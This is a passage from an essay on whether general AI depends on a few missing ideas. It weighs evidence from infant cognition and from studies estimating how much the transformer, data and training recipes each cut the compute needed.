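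The same rule can be used to work out what someone wants. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a ball that jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. When the barrier was gone, the babies looked longer if the ball still jumped than if it took a straight path, as though they expected it to reach its goal efficiently. A program can do this by finding the goal that would make the observed actions most sensible. A group led by Vikash Mansinghka at MIT combined this method with a neural network in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences put its success rate at 98% on tasks modelled on infant common sense. Because the researchers wrote much of that common sense into the program, the result is better evidence of what a competent infant might know than of how an infant could learn it.

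Lake himself later weakened the case for a special architecture. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on thousands of tiny invented languages to give it practice at combining new words by rule. It then combined words in a new language about as systematically as people did, but failed at kinds of generalisation it had not practised. The investor Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* reports a related argument by Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize. He held that transformers could already represent long chains of exact reasoning and lacked only the right way to learn them, which he expected an outsider to find. The high ARC scores since then have come from large companies that trained transformers with reinforcement learning, so he seems to have been partly right that a learning method was missing, but wrong that an outsider would find it.

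These candidates also overlap. In 2022 LeCun published a design with six modules, including a world model, a short-term memory and a cost module with both fixed drives and learned forecasts. That design could count as one architecture or as six ideas. Nobody has yet shown that any candidate closes most of the gap alone.

### How much past progress came from a few ideas

A more objective way to count ideas is to measure how much each past improvement reduced the compute a network needs to reach the same loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They put the transformer's contribution at about sevenfold. Savings multiply, so they should be compared by their logarithms, and log 7 is about 20% of log 22,000. By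 this estimate the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, which suggests that most of the gain came from other improvements.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small networks with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half on their own. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it 7.9-fold at small scale, although multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold reduction.

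They found the rest by looking at how the savings changed with scale. Suppose a transformer's loss, above the part that nobody can remove, falls as aC^(−α) when compute C grows, and an LSTM's falls as bC^(−β). To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs an amount C′ for which bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

C′/C = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β − 1)

The saving is the same at every scale if α equals β, and grows with C if α is larger. For example, if α/β were 1.5, a hundred times more compute would make the transformer's advantage ten times larger. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the measurements to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives a total saving of 3,360-fold, made up as follows.

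| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The table seems to strongly support the view that a few ideas matter most, but it depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the study's LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale in question. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the transformer's lead. And they quote a 60-fold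 gain for the transformer from Ho's group, not the sevenfold figure, and a 60-fold gain would make the transformer's share about 41%.

Byrnes, drawing on an earlier version of the study, reaches a similar conclusion with a rougher method. Apart from the transformer and the correction to the balance between parameters and data, he thinks changes to the learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He attributes the 600-fold drop in cost to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better algorithms (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his explanation is possible.

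Better data may have contributed more than better training recipes. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a typical training recipe and a public collection of text from each stage between 2019 and 2025, and trained small transformers on the combinations. Newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They put the combined saving at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, so the two overlap, as the separate innovations did in Gundlach's experiments. Every recipe they tested used a transformer, so their results leave out the largest change in the table. They also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that many changes to the recipe were valuable because they kept huge training runs from breaking down, not because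 they saved compute.

All these studies measure how much compute a network needs, not how little data it could learn from or whether it could go on learning for years. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training, and suspects that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. If so, a decade of progress contains few improvements of the kind that would bring a machine closer to an infant, and its record of large and small ideas is only a loose guide to how many ideas it would take to get there.

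### What each answer predicts

If Byrnes is right, general intelligence may arrive with little warning. A compact algorithm that needs neither vast data nor much compute could go from a first demonstration to general intelligence quickly, because researchers could run many experiments in a short time. He adds that people usually get close to a method's best performance soon after adopting it, and he takes the short list of large improvements to transformers as weak evidence of this. Until someone discovers the algorithm, language models of any size would probably still need far more data than a child to learn each new skill.

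But a single idea need not produce a sudden jump. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale and grew as developers spent more, so the benefits of even the largest change on record arrived over years. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers could easily overlook such an idea, since it might look unremarkable or even harmful in a cheap experiment. A new method of this kind would appear as a steeper trend, and the companies with the most compute would benefit first.

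If a few ideas are missing, progress should come in steps, each fixing some failures and leaving others. For example, a system with good continual learning might remember its job perfectly and still need hundreds of attempts to learn each new part of it. If many parts are missing, progress should be uneven for longer. Physical common sense, social understanding and planning should each arrive through separate work, and no single addition should help much with all of them.

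If nothing important is missing, the remaining weaknesses should shrink steadily as developers add compute, reinforcement learning environments and better data, and progress should slow if those run short. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises the possibility of such a slowdown in pre-training, because developers can select from the internet only so many times. However, Patel and Han have no evidence that this is happening, and they attribute much of the last two years' progress to reinforcement learning. A long slowdown despite plentiful compute and data would be evidence that something important is missing. Steady gains would be evidence that nothing is missing only if they included learning unfamiliar work from little experience, since a model can improve for a long time on tasks that developers can foresee without getting better at that.
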